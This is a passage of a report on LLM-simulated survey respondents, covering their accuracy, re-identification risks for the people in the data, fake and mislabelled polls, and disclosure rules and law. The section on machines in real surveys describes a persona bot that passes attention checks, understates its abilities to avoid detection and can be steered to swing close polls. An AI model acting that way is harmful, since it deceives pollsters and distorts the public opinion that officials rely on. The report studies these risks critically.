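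An election offers a stricter test because the result cannot be in any model's training data. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same team used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 people in each of 14 states and finalized its forecasts five weeks before the vote.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the winning margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
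| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The table reports root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Much of the gap between the simulation and the polls comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. Removing each method's average lean leaves errors of √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference of that size is weak evidence that one method is generally better.

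Pollsters can also interview people again as an election approaches. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, found that five organisations' final polls in six close Senate races had average errors of 2.1 to 7.2 points. He used the plain average of the errors, so his figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's.

The simulated voters were less accurate when broken down by group. Verasight compared them with the CNN Voter Poll and found that they usually had the direction of the differences between groups right but made the differences too small. The errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The party or past vote of these voters gives the model little information, and more data of the same kind might not help.

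Verasight built the systems itself by imitating popular industry methods, so these reports don't test the products that Simile, Aaru or Electric Twin sell. Vendors can reasonably reply that a company with better data could have a better simulation. That reply would be more convincing if they published their own forecasts, including results for each group, before anyone knew the answers.

### What a model does with someone's demographic details

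Richer twins also require real people's records, so it matters how much those records improve the predictions. In November 2026, Wang, Shan and Ku tested this in *Necessary for What?*, using a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity. They gave 11 open models eight answers from each American respondent and had the models predict that person's answers to other questions. One version of the prompt also included 15 demographic details about the respondent, while another used a stranger's details instead.

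Adding a person's own details improved the typical model's individual predictions by only 1% to 3%. Without those details, the model's error on national results was between 22 and 51 points, and adding them reduced it by less than a point. Using a stranger's details instead reduced that error about as much.

Comparisons between groups improved much more. The researchers looked at 1,281 group differences in the Pew survey, each at least 5 points and too large to be due to chance.

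| Information in the prompt | Differences reproduced by the typical model |
|---|---|
| Eight answers only | 22.6% |
| Eight answers and the person's own details | 41.8% |
| Eight answers and a stranger's details | 11.6% |

Even with the right details, the models missed more than half of the differences. When they did show a clear difference, it was in the wrong direction about one time in nine. A statistical model with the same information reproduced 82% of the differences, but it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, and a new question has no such answers yet.

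The models reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but 22% of those in attitudes. In the Pew survey, the share who didn't want the federal government to make economic inequality a priority was 20 points higher among White respondents than among Black respondents, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

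Some reversals could damage a minority's reputation. In the survey of national identity, Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, but six of the models reversed this result.

The stranger's details also show where the models' group differences come from. People with household incomes of at least $100,000 are actually 45 points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. When Wang, Shan and Ku sorted the typical model's answers by the stranger's income given in the prompt, the gap was 51 points. When they sorted the same answers by each person's actual income, the gap was 2 points, even though the prompts contained eight of that person's real answers. The model's answers therefore reflected the income in the prompt and very little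 about the actual person. A vendor that reproduces known differences between rich and poor to prove its twins are realistic may only be showing that the model responds to the income it is given.

Better models reduced the errors somewhat. In each of five model families, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reproduced 58.5%, and the larger Gemma 4, which a researcher can run privately, reproduced 60.2%.

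These models mostly made groups too similar, whereas Pew's digital twins made them too different. This may be partly because Wang, Shan and Ku used the probability a model assigned to each option, while Pew took a single answer from each twin, which can make a majority view look almost unanimous.

### The cost to the people in the data

Survey participants agreed to answer questions, and most can't have expected a model to answer more questions in their place. Their data can also identify them. The table shows the share of 1,000 Pew respondents whose details matched nobody else's in the survey's public file of 6,878 people.

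| Demographic details in the prompt | Unique on those details alone | Unique with eight answers added |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 7 | 6.5% | 94% |
| 10 | 47% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 95% | 100% |

Eight answers alone single out fewer than one respondent in five, but combined with region, sex, age group and education they single out nine in ten. The file has no names, but someone who already knew enough of these facts about a neighbour could find the right record and read the rest. Wang, Shan and Ku did not estimate how often anyone would know enough to do this, and a person who is unique among the 6,878 respondents may have many matches in the whole country.

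Those figures are for the whole sample, but members of small groups are easier to identify. In a town of 50,000 adults, 10% might be women between 30 and 49 with a degree. If 80% of the town is Christian and 0.4% is Sikh, and religion is unrelated to the other traits, 4,000 of these women are Christian and 20 are Sikh. Adding a detail that one person in 20 shares, such as being widowed, leaves 200 Christians and one Sikh.

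Researchers can limit the risk by giving the model only the details that define the groups they want to compare. Leaving out religion had little effect on comparisons by traits still in the prompt, but the share of religious differences that the typical model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. So a study of Sikhs has to tell the model which respondents are Sikh. The models' worst errors about attitudes also involved religion and ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, so people would be giving up the most privacy in the cases where the models describe their views least accurately.

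Running a model on the researcher's own computers at least keeps the records away from technology companies. The licence for the German survey required something close to this, and Kinzinger and Hartmann could not use closed commercial models. Researchers may therefore have to choose between the strongest model and better privacy protection. The choice gets harder as twins improve, because the most detailed German twins contained 766 facts and answers about each person.

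### What would show that a new system had closed the gap

Better data and models have reduced some errors. They can make digital twins' answers as varied as people's, rank individuals more accurately, and bring results on familiar political questions close to those of a poll. Results have not improved as much on new questions or on attitudes that divide religious and ethnic groups. Larger models reproduce more of these group differences, but the best still miss about 40% of those in the Pew survey.

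A convincing test would use new questions, mostly about attitudes, and the vendor would finalize its simulated answers before anyone interviewed the public. The German study tested few attitudes, and many published experiments are in the models' training text. Peng and colleagues have released their data so that anyone can test new systems on it, but those answers may also end up in the training text of future models.

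The test would need enough people from each minority to detect an error. With 400 randomly chosen members of a group, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the group's figure and 7 for the difference between it and another group of the same size. The vendor should report the error for every group, the spread of answers within it, and how many differences between groups the simulation got in the wrong direction.

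The results also need baselines for comparison. A twin that uses hundreds of private answers should be clearly more accurate than one with 14 demographic facts, and both should be more accurate than assuming that the minority agrees with everyone else. Swapping demographic details between people, as Wang, Shan and Ku did, would show whether the system had learned about the individuals or was still relying on their demographic labels.

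## How simulated or invented answers are passed off as public opinion

Unlike a company that buys a silicon sample, someone who reads a percentage in the news can't demand the tests described above, and often doesn't know that a model produced the figure or that somebody made it up. People tend to call all such figures "fake polls", a label that covers several practices.

| Practice | Where the answers come from | First victim |
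|---|---|---|
| Inventing a poll | Somebody makes up the percentages | Readers |
| Reporting a simulation as a poll | A language model prompted with personas | Readers |
| Sending officials comments in citizens' names | Templates or a language model | Officials |
| Having machines fill in real surveys | Programs posing as respondents | The pollster |

A more accurate model would make an undisclosed simulation less misleading, but it would also make AI-generated answers in a real survey harder to detect. It wouldn't prevent invented polls, because people can make up results without a model.

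### Median Strategies

In August 2026 a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published three fake polls, on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin and the races for governor of Nevada and mayor of Los Angeles. In its first social media post, the firm promised "Trustworthy polling, rebuilt" (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*).

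The Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, 23 points ahead of David Crowley, a county executive. Most observers already expected Hong to win, but Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). The Los Angeles poll was more surprising because it gave Mayor Karen Bass a lead of nearly 12 points over Nithya Raman, a city council member, despite Bass's low approval rating.

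NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’* describes the Los Angeles poll as three pages long, with one sentence on methodology. Median claimed to have surveyed 560 voters, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results in L.A* (2026), which takes these details from the Los Angeles Times. The sample didn't exist, but the stated margin matches what the usual formula gives for 560 people.

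Bass posted the poll on X as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The California Post and several local television and radio stations were also fooled, according to CalMatters' *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). Bass's spokesman later said campaign leaders had read Median's memo and thought the poll was legitimate because several news outlets had reported it. By that reasoning, every outlet that repeats a false poll makes it look more reliable. Mark Baldassare, who runs surveys at the Public Policy Institute of California, advised, "Call the pollster".

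The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects and averages polls, noticed that Median hadn't said who ran it. They wrote to ask for more information, got no reply and left Median's polls out of their databases. Then Noah Goldberg, who covers city hall for the Los Angeles Times, kept asking questions. On 17 August, Median admitted that it had made up the results, called the project a "short-term social experiment" and took down its website.

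Three days later The Guardian used domain registrations and a profile on the programming site GitHub to identify the founder as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. In an interview summarised in Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, Prakash said that he had worked alone, had wanted to see whether fake polls could spread easily, and had not expected the California press to pick one up. He apologised to three of the campaigns and denied being paid or betting on the races. Berkemeyer's *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* adds that he was also frustrated with real pollsters, who had overstated one candidate's margin in Michigan's Senate primary.

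It is hard to accept that this was an experiment in any useful sense. Prakash confessed only after a reporter started asking questions, so nobody knows whether or when he would otherwise have told the public. Mindy Romero, who directs the Center for Inclusive Democracy, told CalMatters that it "sounds like an excuse for very bad behavior".

Prakash did use AI, but he said he used it to build the website. None of these accounts suggests that a language model produced the percentages, and the pollsters' professional body, AAPOR (2026), concluded that the responses "were simply made up". Axios nevertheless presents the case as part of an AI-enabled flood of synthetic content. AI probably made the fraud easier, since one person could quickly put up a professional-looking website. But Median is not an example of a silicon sample, so it provides no evidence about how accurate silicon samples are.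 People were inventing polls long before language models existed. In 2010 the blog Daily Kos said that the polls it had bought from the firm Research 2000 were fraudulent.

### A forger who answered the questions

After Median's confession, Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, admitted that her checks could fail. "There is a universe where they could have come up with plausible answers", she told Peoples and colleagues. Another fake pollster had already come up with plausible answers.

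Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 and released polls on many of the year's closest races. When the polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked who was behind it, Wedgewood gave two names, and FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the men had worked in polling. According to *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026), Wedgewood also answered questions from The New York Times about sampling, weighting and funding. FiftyPlusOne and the Times then included its polls. The head of data science at PollHub, another aggregator, put his own money towards a Wedgewood poll of Nebraska to support new pollsters.

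On 15 October Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne a file of raw survey data, which was also fraudulent. Five days later, when the website asked for comment on its investigation, Wedgewood admitted on X that it had fabricated almost everything except the Nebraska poll. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, defend their original checks, arguing that experienced pollsters often leave a firm, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation. That seems fair, but it also means a patient forger can pass the checks.

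Wedgewood admitted that it had no "real data" behind most of its releases, which leaves open whether a person or a model made up the answers. The case still matters for silicon samples because they make invented polls harder to expose. The obvious check is to ask for the individual responses. Someone who made up only the percentages has none to show, but anyone who can run a language model can generate them. The tests described earlier might reveal that the answers vary too little or fit together too neatly, but they require real answers for comparison, and few people who receive a poll have time to run them.

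Wedgewood's figures also spread through chatbots. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a project that put common voters' questions about 63 races to seven AI and search services. Between 24 July and 20 October, 869 of about 152,000 answers (about 0.6%) quoted a Wedgewood poll. These answers covered 15 races. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest. The group found no doubts about the pollster in any of the answers it reviewed.

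The chatbots cited tables on polling websites, including FiftyPlusOne in 97 answers, but never Wedgewood's own website. A voter who checked the source would have found a respected organisation. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the figures most often (298 answers) and Google's Gemini least often (13), so some services can avoid the problem more easily than others.

### Real simulations without the label

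Fewer cases of simulated answers published as a survey have been confirmed than cases of invented polls, perhaps because readers are so unlikely to notice. In one case, a 2026 Axios article on maternal health cited a finding that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The finding came from a simulation by Aaru, and no people had answered the question. Axios didn't mention this at first, but later added an editor's note and a clarification.

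The finding was unremarkable and may well be true. Hardly anybody checks a plausible figure about trust in nurses, whereas a poll with a 23-point lead attracts attention and an election eventually tests it. Even if its numbers were right, the article could mislead, because readers would have assumed that some patients had been able to say they distrusted their doctors. Patients who do distrust them, and who may belong disproportionately to certain minorities, had no chance to say so.

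Aaru had not hidden that it runs simulations, so the fault lay in how the figure was reported. This is probably the most common way an honest simulation becomes a false poll, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. A vendor calls its product a simulation, a client puts "new research" in a press release, and a journalist who is short of time writes "survey".

The Public Sentiment Institute, a small pollster, interviewed people about Florida's primary for governor and then changed some of their answers. Its analysts thought that Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, was doing suspiciously well. They picked out Collins supporters whose profiles resembled those of another candidate's supporters and "leaned those respondents toward James Fishback". They described this in a review published after Fishback had done much worse than their polls suggested. The website FiftyPlusOne found that Fishback's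 campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June for polling. In August the firm had stated that no candidate had paid for its latest survey. FiftyPlusOne banned the firm permanently.

No language model was involved here either, but the analysts inferred people's opinions from their profiles, much like a model given a persona prompt. They trusted these inferences more than what the people had told them. This does the most harm to unusual members of a group. A Black Republican's real answers, for example, look like a mistake in the data to someone who believes that a profile determines an opinion.

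### Comments in other people's names

Officials also learn about public opinion from the comments they receive on proposed rules. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported after an investigation that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

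Both sides faked support. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for more than 8.5 million of the comments, all in favour of repealing net neutrality rules. The companies' contractors submitted many of these in the names of real people who had never agreed to it. A 19-year-old student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

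The wording came from templates, so analysts could find many of the fakes by searching for repeated phrases. Language models remove that clue because they can write each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the government's website received on the proposal. People Weiss asked to tell them from human comments did no better than guessing. He told the officials and withdrew the comments, so this was closer to a genuine experiment than anything Median did.

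In 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area considered rules to phase out gas-powered heaters, and opponents sent it more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that when the agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The board had rejected the rules by then. Three denials aren't enough to show how many comments were false, and some board members might have voted the same way without the comments.

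Nobody selects commenters at random, so even genuine comments are a poor measure of how many people hold a view. Officials are supposed to read them for arguments and facts. But a fake comment can do more harm than a fake percentage in one way, by replacing a real person's testimony. If a campaign signs a disabled woman's name to a letter she never saw, an official who reads it has no reason to suspect that she might disagree.

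### Machines in real surveys

Even an honest pollster can publish machine-written answers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, demonstrated this in 2025 in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. He built a program that adopts a persona, fills in online surveys as that person and keeps track of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, questions that pollsters include to catch careless or automated respondents. It also understated its abilities on questions designed to be easy for a machine and hard for a person.

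A single added instruction could make the program favour one side. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election, at about five cents per completed survey. So few would have been enough because the polls were close. If 750 people in a poll of 1,500 choose one candidate, 735 choose the other and 15 are undecided, adding 16 false respondents who choose the second candidate reverses the lead. The calculation doesn't show that anybody did this to those polls.

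Most people who cheat on surveys want the money. Pew Research Center's Courtney Kennedy gives the example of someone who runs five AI accounts on opt-in panels, completes 200 surveys a day with each and earns $1 per survey, or $30,000 a month. Pew's own panel members can't sign themselves up. They take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month.

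Opt-in pollsters therefore need a way to remove false respondents. Mercer compared three methods on the sample of 11,114 people described earlier. The first was the trap questions, such as whether people used a social network that Pew had made up. The second was Sentry, a commercial screening system that asks a few questions before the survey and inspects the respondent's device and location. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and kept only the people it could find in a national file of registered voters.

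The table shows how many of the remaining respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of dishonest answers.

| Method | Respondents removed | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Hispanic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 2% or less | 2% or less |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 25% | 18% |

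Checking people's identities made the sample worse. About half of the respondents declined to give their details. Only 3% of them answered yes that often, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Honest people evidently have reasons to keep their addresses private, while some cheats can supply details that match a real voter, who may be someone else. Matching against the voter file also removed Black and Hispanic respondents at a rate 6 points higher than White respondents.

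Trap questions worked best on this measure, but they were designed to catch people who click without reading. A program like Westwood's would answer no if asked whether it had been to the International Space Station. Pew collected these answers in November 2024, and its staff classified only about 1% of the written replies as probably AI-generated, though they warned that they might have missed subtler ones. The study is good evidence about cheats in general, but much weaker evidence about the AI programs that pollsters face now.

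### Why minority opinion is an easy target

The election showed that Prakash's Wisconsin poll was wrong. Reporters could check the Los Angeles poll against what they knew about an unpopular mayor. A false claim about what a small community thinks can't be checked in either way, because the community doesn't vote separately and there may be no other poll of it.

Suppose a developer announces that 61% of a city's Somali residents want an old market demolished, and the true figure is 51%. A newspaper could check the claim with a random survey of 100 Somali residents, but this would be expensive. With a margin of error of about 10 points, the survey would rule out the developer's figure only about half the time. Existing surveys wouldn't help much, because a national survey of 5,000 people includes only about 50 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and they don't all live in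 one city.

If residents object, the developer can reply that a few angry people at a meeting don't represent everyone, which is also true of real community leaders. A false percentage can then seem better than genuine testimony because it supposedly includes the people who stayed at home. Outsiders may also find a figure from a language model more convincing than they should, because models sometimes describe a group as outsiders do. An official who shares outsiders' assumptions will see nothing odd in the result.

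Small groups are also the easiest to distort when fake respondents join a real survey. Suppose half of the 1,500 people in a poll support a measure, including half of the 50 who belong to a minority. If 16 AI respondents join, claim to belong to that minority and support the measure, overall support rises from 50% to 50.5%, which nobody would notice, but support within the minority rises from 50% to 62%. Dishonest respondents already do something like this without any political motive. In Mercer's sample, the share of people flagged by trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among those who said they were Hispanic than among those who said they were White.

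### Whether published polls change anything

Passing off simulated or invented answers as public opinion matters partly because politicians and donors clearly follow polls, though it is hard to measure how much a particular poll changes what they do.

Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, was seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate when Wedgewood published a false poll in late June that put her in single digits. She says that her fundraising "dried up" and reporters began asking whether she would leave the race, which she later did. Her account is believable, but Greenwood is right to call the effects alleged, because donors may have had other reasons to give up on her and we can't know how the campaign would have gone without the poll.

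The 2022 midterm elections are a broader example, involving skewed polls rather than invented ones. Many of these polls pointed to a "red wave" of Republican victories that never came. Some came from beginners, including Patriot Polling, which two high school students had founded. FiftyPlusOne suspended Patriot Polling in 2026 when it didn't answer questions about its methods. Steven Law, whose group spent $280 million on Republican Senate campaigns, told reporters that such polls had "a substantial, distorting impact on how people spent money", according to The Spokesman-Review. Law was describing other people's mistakes, since his own private polls showed no wave.

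Betting markets offer a rare direct measurement of the effect of false polls. On Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins, the price for Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes, so traders briefly thought her about 2 percentage points more likely to win. The false polls of Wisconsin and Nevada did not visibly move prices. Peoples and colleagues note that a typical trade on the Los Angeles race was under $10, so it would not have taken many people to move the price.

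Experiments can separate the effect of a poll from the rest of a campaign. In a 2014 study, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra told Americans how popular certain policies were and found that people became somewhat more likely to support a policy when they believed many others did. Such effects are usually modest, and people with weak opinions are easier to sway than those with strong ones.

The evidence on whether polls influence politicians is mixed. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico in 2008 about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received them were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 American legislators a website with estimates of opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were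 no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. A poll can evidently change a legislator's vote, but only if the legislator pays attention to it.

Those experiments used genuine figures about whole districts. An official deciding something about a small minority may have only one figure, which might give it more influence, but few studies have tested this directly. In an interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. If people believe them, later surveys of real respondents could start to match the simulation, and a pollster who checked it against those surveys would conclude that it had been right.

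## Disclosure rules, codes and law

Pollsters' associations and governments have dealt with simulated survey responses mainly by requiring disclosure. Presenting a silicon sample as a poll now breaks several professional codes and possibly a law, but anyone who labels it honestly will usually comply with all of them, even if the figures for a minority are badly wrong.

### What pollsters must disclose

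The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has some of the most detailed rules. In June 2026 its members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026), which now defines participants and respondents as human beings. Synthetic responses and digital twins don't count as participants, and researchers who include them in a study of public opinion must identify them. Researchers must not describe AI-generated data with words such as "poll" or "survey".

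The code requires researchers to disclose 12 items when they release results to the public or to a client. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, issued in July 2026 for the organisations in its Transparency Initiative, repeats them almost word for word. The following parts matter most for a simulation.

| Subject | What researchers must state |
|---|---|
| Source of the sample | Whether it came from random selection, volunteers, AI or a mixture |
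| Mixed samples | That not all participants were human |
| Method | How they generated the AI responses |
| Size | The number of human responses from each source |
| Task | What AI did, such as generating answers, interviewing people or cleaning data |
| Checks | At which steps researchers validated the AI's output, and how |
| Limitations | The limitations of the study, including those of any AI tools |

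The second item is slightly odd because the code defines participants as human. A more serious weakness is that researchers may answer "unknown" about the AI's task and about validation. A firm that bought its simulation from a vendor can therefore comply by saying it doesn't know whether anyone checked it.

The items on AI began as proposals from the task force led by Rothschild and colleagues. The task force exempts AI that helps to draft questions or write the report, because readers can judge both for themselves. It also advises against reporting the number of AI instances, which depends on technical details and indicates little about quality. But its sample statement for a fully synthetic study begins by describing the results as "based on 500 synthetic responses", which a hurried reader could mistake for a poll of 500 people. The later explanation that synthetic responses can't have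 a margin of error is more useful.

Rothschild and colleagues also drew up a longer list of voluntary disclosures to help others reproduce a study. It covers the model's name and version, the dates of use, any further training, settings such as temperature, the prompts and the code. Researchers should also explain why they chose the model and describe any biases they know of. Since the order of details in a persona prompt can shift a topline by ten points, nobody can properly check a silicon sample without the prompts. The task force urges journals to make these disclosures a condition of publication, but it has no power over journals or vendors. Researchers should report any details they can't get from a vendor as missing.

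AAPOR (2026) has also stopped reviewing its code on a fixed five-year cycle, which should make it easier to keep up with the technology.

### Market research codes and official guidance

Many buyers of silicon samples are companies doing market research, a field with its own codes. Members of the Insights Association, an American trade body, must follow its *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026). The code's definition of synthetic data includes digital twins and "sample boosting", which means adding simulated members of a group with too few real respondents. Members must clearly distinguish AI-generated data from data collected from people. They must also disclose the model and version, which AAPOR lists as a voluntary disclosure.

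Members must regularly evaluate their models for bias, including bias from demographic or cultural variables, but the code doesn't require them to publish the results. They must release enough technical information for outsiders to judge published findings, unless "legitimate proprietary or contractual restrictions" prevent it. A vendor that regards its whole method as a trade secret could use that exception to withhold much of this information.

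Two articles by members of the Insights Association's standards committee apply the code to synthetic respondents. The earlier one, *IA's Code In Action*, calls the method experimental and warns that it may turn out to be "synthetic snake oil". In June 2026, Courtright, in *Code in Action*, advised researchers to state whether findings come from people, synthetic participants or both, and not to present synthetic answers as equivalent to human ones without appropriate validation. Courtright is a former head of the association and now an executive at the research company Sago.

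Outside the United States, the best-known code is that of ESOMAR, a global association of researchers, and the International Chamber of Commerce. ESOMAR (2025) called that year's revision the most substantial in nearly a decade and gave the growing use of synthetic data as one reason for it. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* adds that the public increasingly doubts published numbers. ESOMAR also publishes 20 questions for buyers of AI-based research, on topics such as human oversight and the origin of the data. A buyer interested in a minority should also ask about the error for that group.

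The UK Statistics Authority has ethical guidance on synthetic datasets, which are usually artificial versions of confidential records. Much of it would also suit silicon samples. Under the guidance, people who create synthetic data should label it as synthetic and describe its intended use, the method, its limitations and how closely it resembles the real data. People who publish results from it should explain why they didn't use the original data. A city that simulated its disabled residents to avoid paying for interviews would therefore be expected to disclose that reason. The guidance is advisory and carries no penalty.

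### A model disclosure for a partly synthetic study

Suppose the city that wants to remove bus stops interviews 80 disabled residents and uses their answers to correct its simulation, as in the earlier example of rectification. It could publish the result with this statement:

> We estimate, partly from answers generated by a language model, that 43% of disabled residents support our plan for the buses. Between 2 and 13 November 2026, our staff telephoned people chosen at random from the register of disabled travel passes, and 80 answered. Disabled residents without a pass could not take part. We asked, "Should the city remove every third bus stop to make buses faster, and pay for minibuses that disabled residents can book?" Thirty-six of the 80 (45%) said yes, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. We did not pay the respondents or weight their answers. We also had the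 model (name and version) answer for 2,000 invented residents with the same mix of ages, neighbourhoods and disabilities as the pass holders, and 58% of its answers were yes. As a check, we had the model answer for the 80 real people, who had agreed to this. It gave 60% support instead of 45%, and it matched the person's own answer in 56 cases. We therefore lowered the 58% by 15 points to 43%, which has a margin of error of about 12 points. We interviewed 11 blind people and 19 wheelchair users, too few to check the model for either group. The model may be wrong about them in ways we can't detect, so we publish no separate figures for them. The city paid for and carried out this study. Our prompts are on the city's website.

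The statement covers AAPOR's main items. It also gives the result from human respondents alone, the size of the model's error, and the number of interviews in two smaller groups. The uncorrected 58% has no margin of error, for the reason given earlier.

The interviews alone gave a slightly more precise figure, so a reader might ask why the city used a model at all. If the city had published only the 43% and a note that it had used AI, outsiders could not have raised that objection.

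### Laws on labels, polls and advertising

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required certain labels since 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on interpreting it, though the EU's courts have the final word. Some duties apply to providers, which supply AI systems, and others to deployers, which use them professionally.

Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. The European Commission applies this rule to such output from digital twins of people, but exempts short sequences of numbers, letters or symbols. A twin's written complaint about a hospital would therefore need a mark, but its rating of 2 out of 5 would not. Silicon samples consist largely of such ratings. Companies may also leave strictly technical output unmarked if it stays in-house, but a vendor's report on public opinion would be unlikely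 to qualify. An amendment extended the deadline for marking output from existing systems to 2 December 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including politics and public services. They don't have to if someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to at least check the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. A consultant's advice to a client also needs no label, because it isn't published.

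These rules fit silicon samples poorly. If a journalist writes an article about the results of a simulated survey, the article probably doesn't count as AI-generated text, even though a model generated every answer behind it. If a model writes the article, it doesn't need a label once an editor has reviewed it. A careful fact-checker should discover that no person answered the questions, but Article 50 doesn't clearly require the editor to tell readers.

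A 1977 French law regulates polls connected directly or indirectly with electoral debate. At a 2025 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament said the law defines a poll as a statistical inquiry that measures a population's opinions by questioning a representative sample. Pollsters must give details of their methods to a commission. Its representatives told the Assemblée nationale that it checks every such poll within 24 to 48 hours of receiving it. They also said legislators originally wanted to stop people from posing as polling institutes and publishing figures that looked like serious polls. In 2026, Median Strategies did much what those legislators had wanted to prevent.

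Anyone who calls an inquiry connected with electoral debate a poll when it doesn't meet the legal definition can be fined €75,000. A silicon sample probably doesn't meet it, because nobody is questioned, though a vendor might argue that its personas are a representative sample. But a campaign that called its simulation an "opinion forecast" might avoid both the fine and the commission's checks. The law probably wouldn't cover the bus plan unless it became an election issue.

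Consumer law can apply when somebody uses simulated opinions to sell something. EU law bans traders from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. If a company advertised that 80% of women preferred its toothpaste without having asked any, the commission could reasonably call this deceptive. A rule it adopted in 2024 also bans fake reviews and testimonials, including those attributed to people who don't exist, so quoting a simulated customer as a real one would be especially risky.

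The commission can also challenge vendors' accuracy claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it scored 53% in tests on general text. A vendor that sells a silicon sample with an accuracy figure from somebody else's study could face similar action. These laws offer little protection against a campaign or council that uses a simulation to argue for a policy.

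### Consent and ethics review

Under the Insights Association's code, researchers need fresh consent before they use someone's data in a way that differs materially from what the person agreed to. The association's earlier article concludes that making a synthetic replica of a participant probably counts as such a use. Yet the minimum it recommends is telling participants that future studies may use their data, which gives them little idea that a model will answer new questions in their place. Courtright is stricter and wants researchers to mention modelling or simulation in plain terms. If an old consent form doesn't cover such uses, she advises researchers to assess carefully whether the data is appropriate, which leaves the decision to those who want to build the replicas.

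The code also requires informed consent before anyone uses personal data to train AI. Researchers often build a twin by putting someone's answers into a prompt, without training a model on them, so they might claim this rule doesn't apply. The rule on materially different uses would still apply.

EU data protection law is stricter and applies regardless of membership. Anyone who processes information about an identifiable person needs a legal basis, and a new use must generally be compatible with the original purpose. The law treats reuse for scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, which helps universities more clearly than vendors. It also gives special protection to data on political opinions, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and nearly every opinion survey contains some of these. Using such data generally requires explicit consent or a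 specific exception. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't cover anonymous data, but deleting names isn't always enough to make data anonymous, as the Pew survey discussed earlier showed. A person who has consented can also withdraw that consent. A vendor that keeps each twin's data in a separate file could then delete that file, but removing one person's answers from a model already trained on them is much harder. The European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are preparing joint guidelines on how this law and the AI Act fit together.

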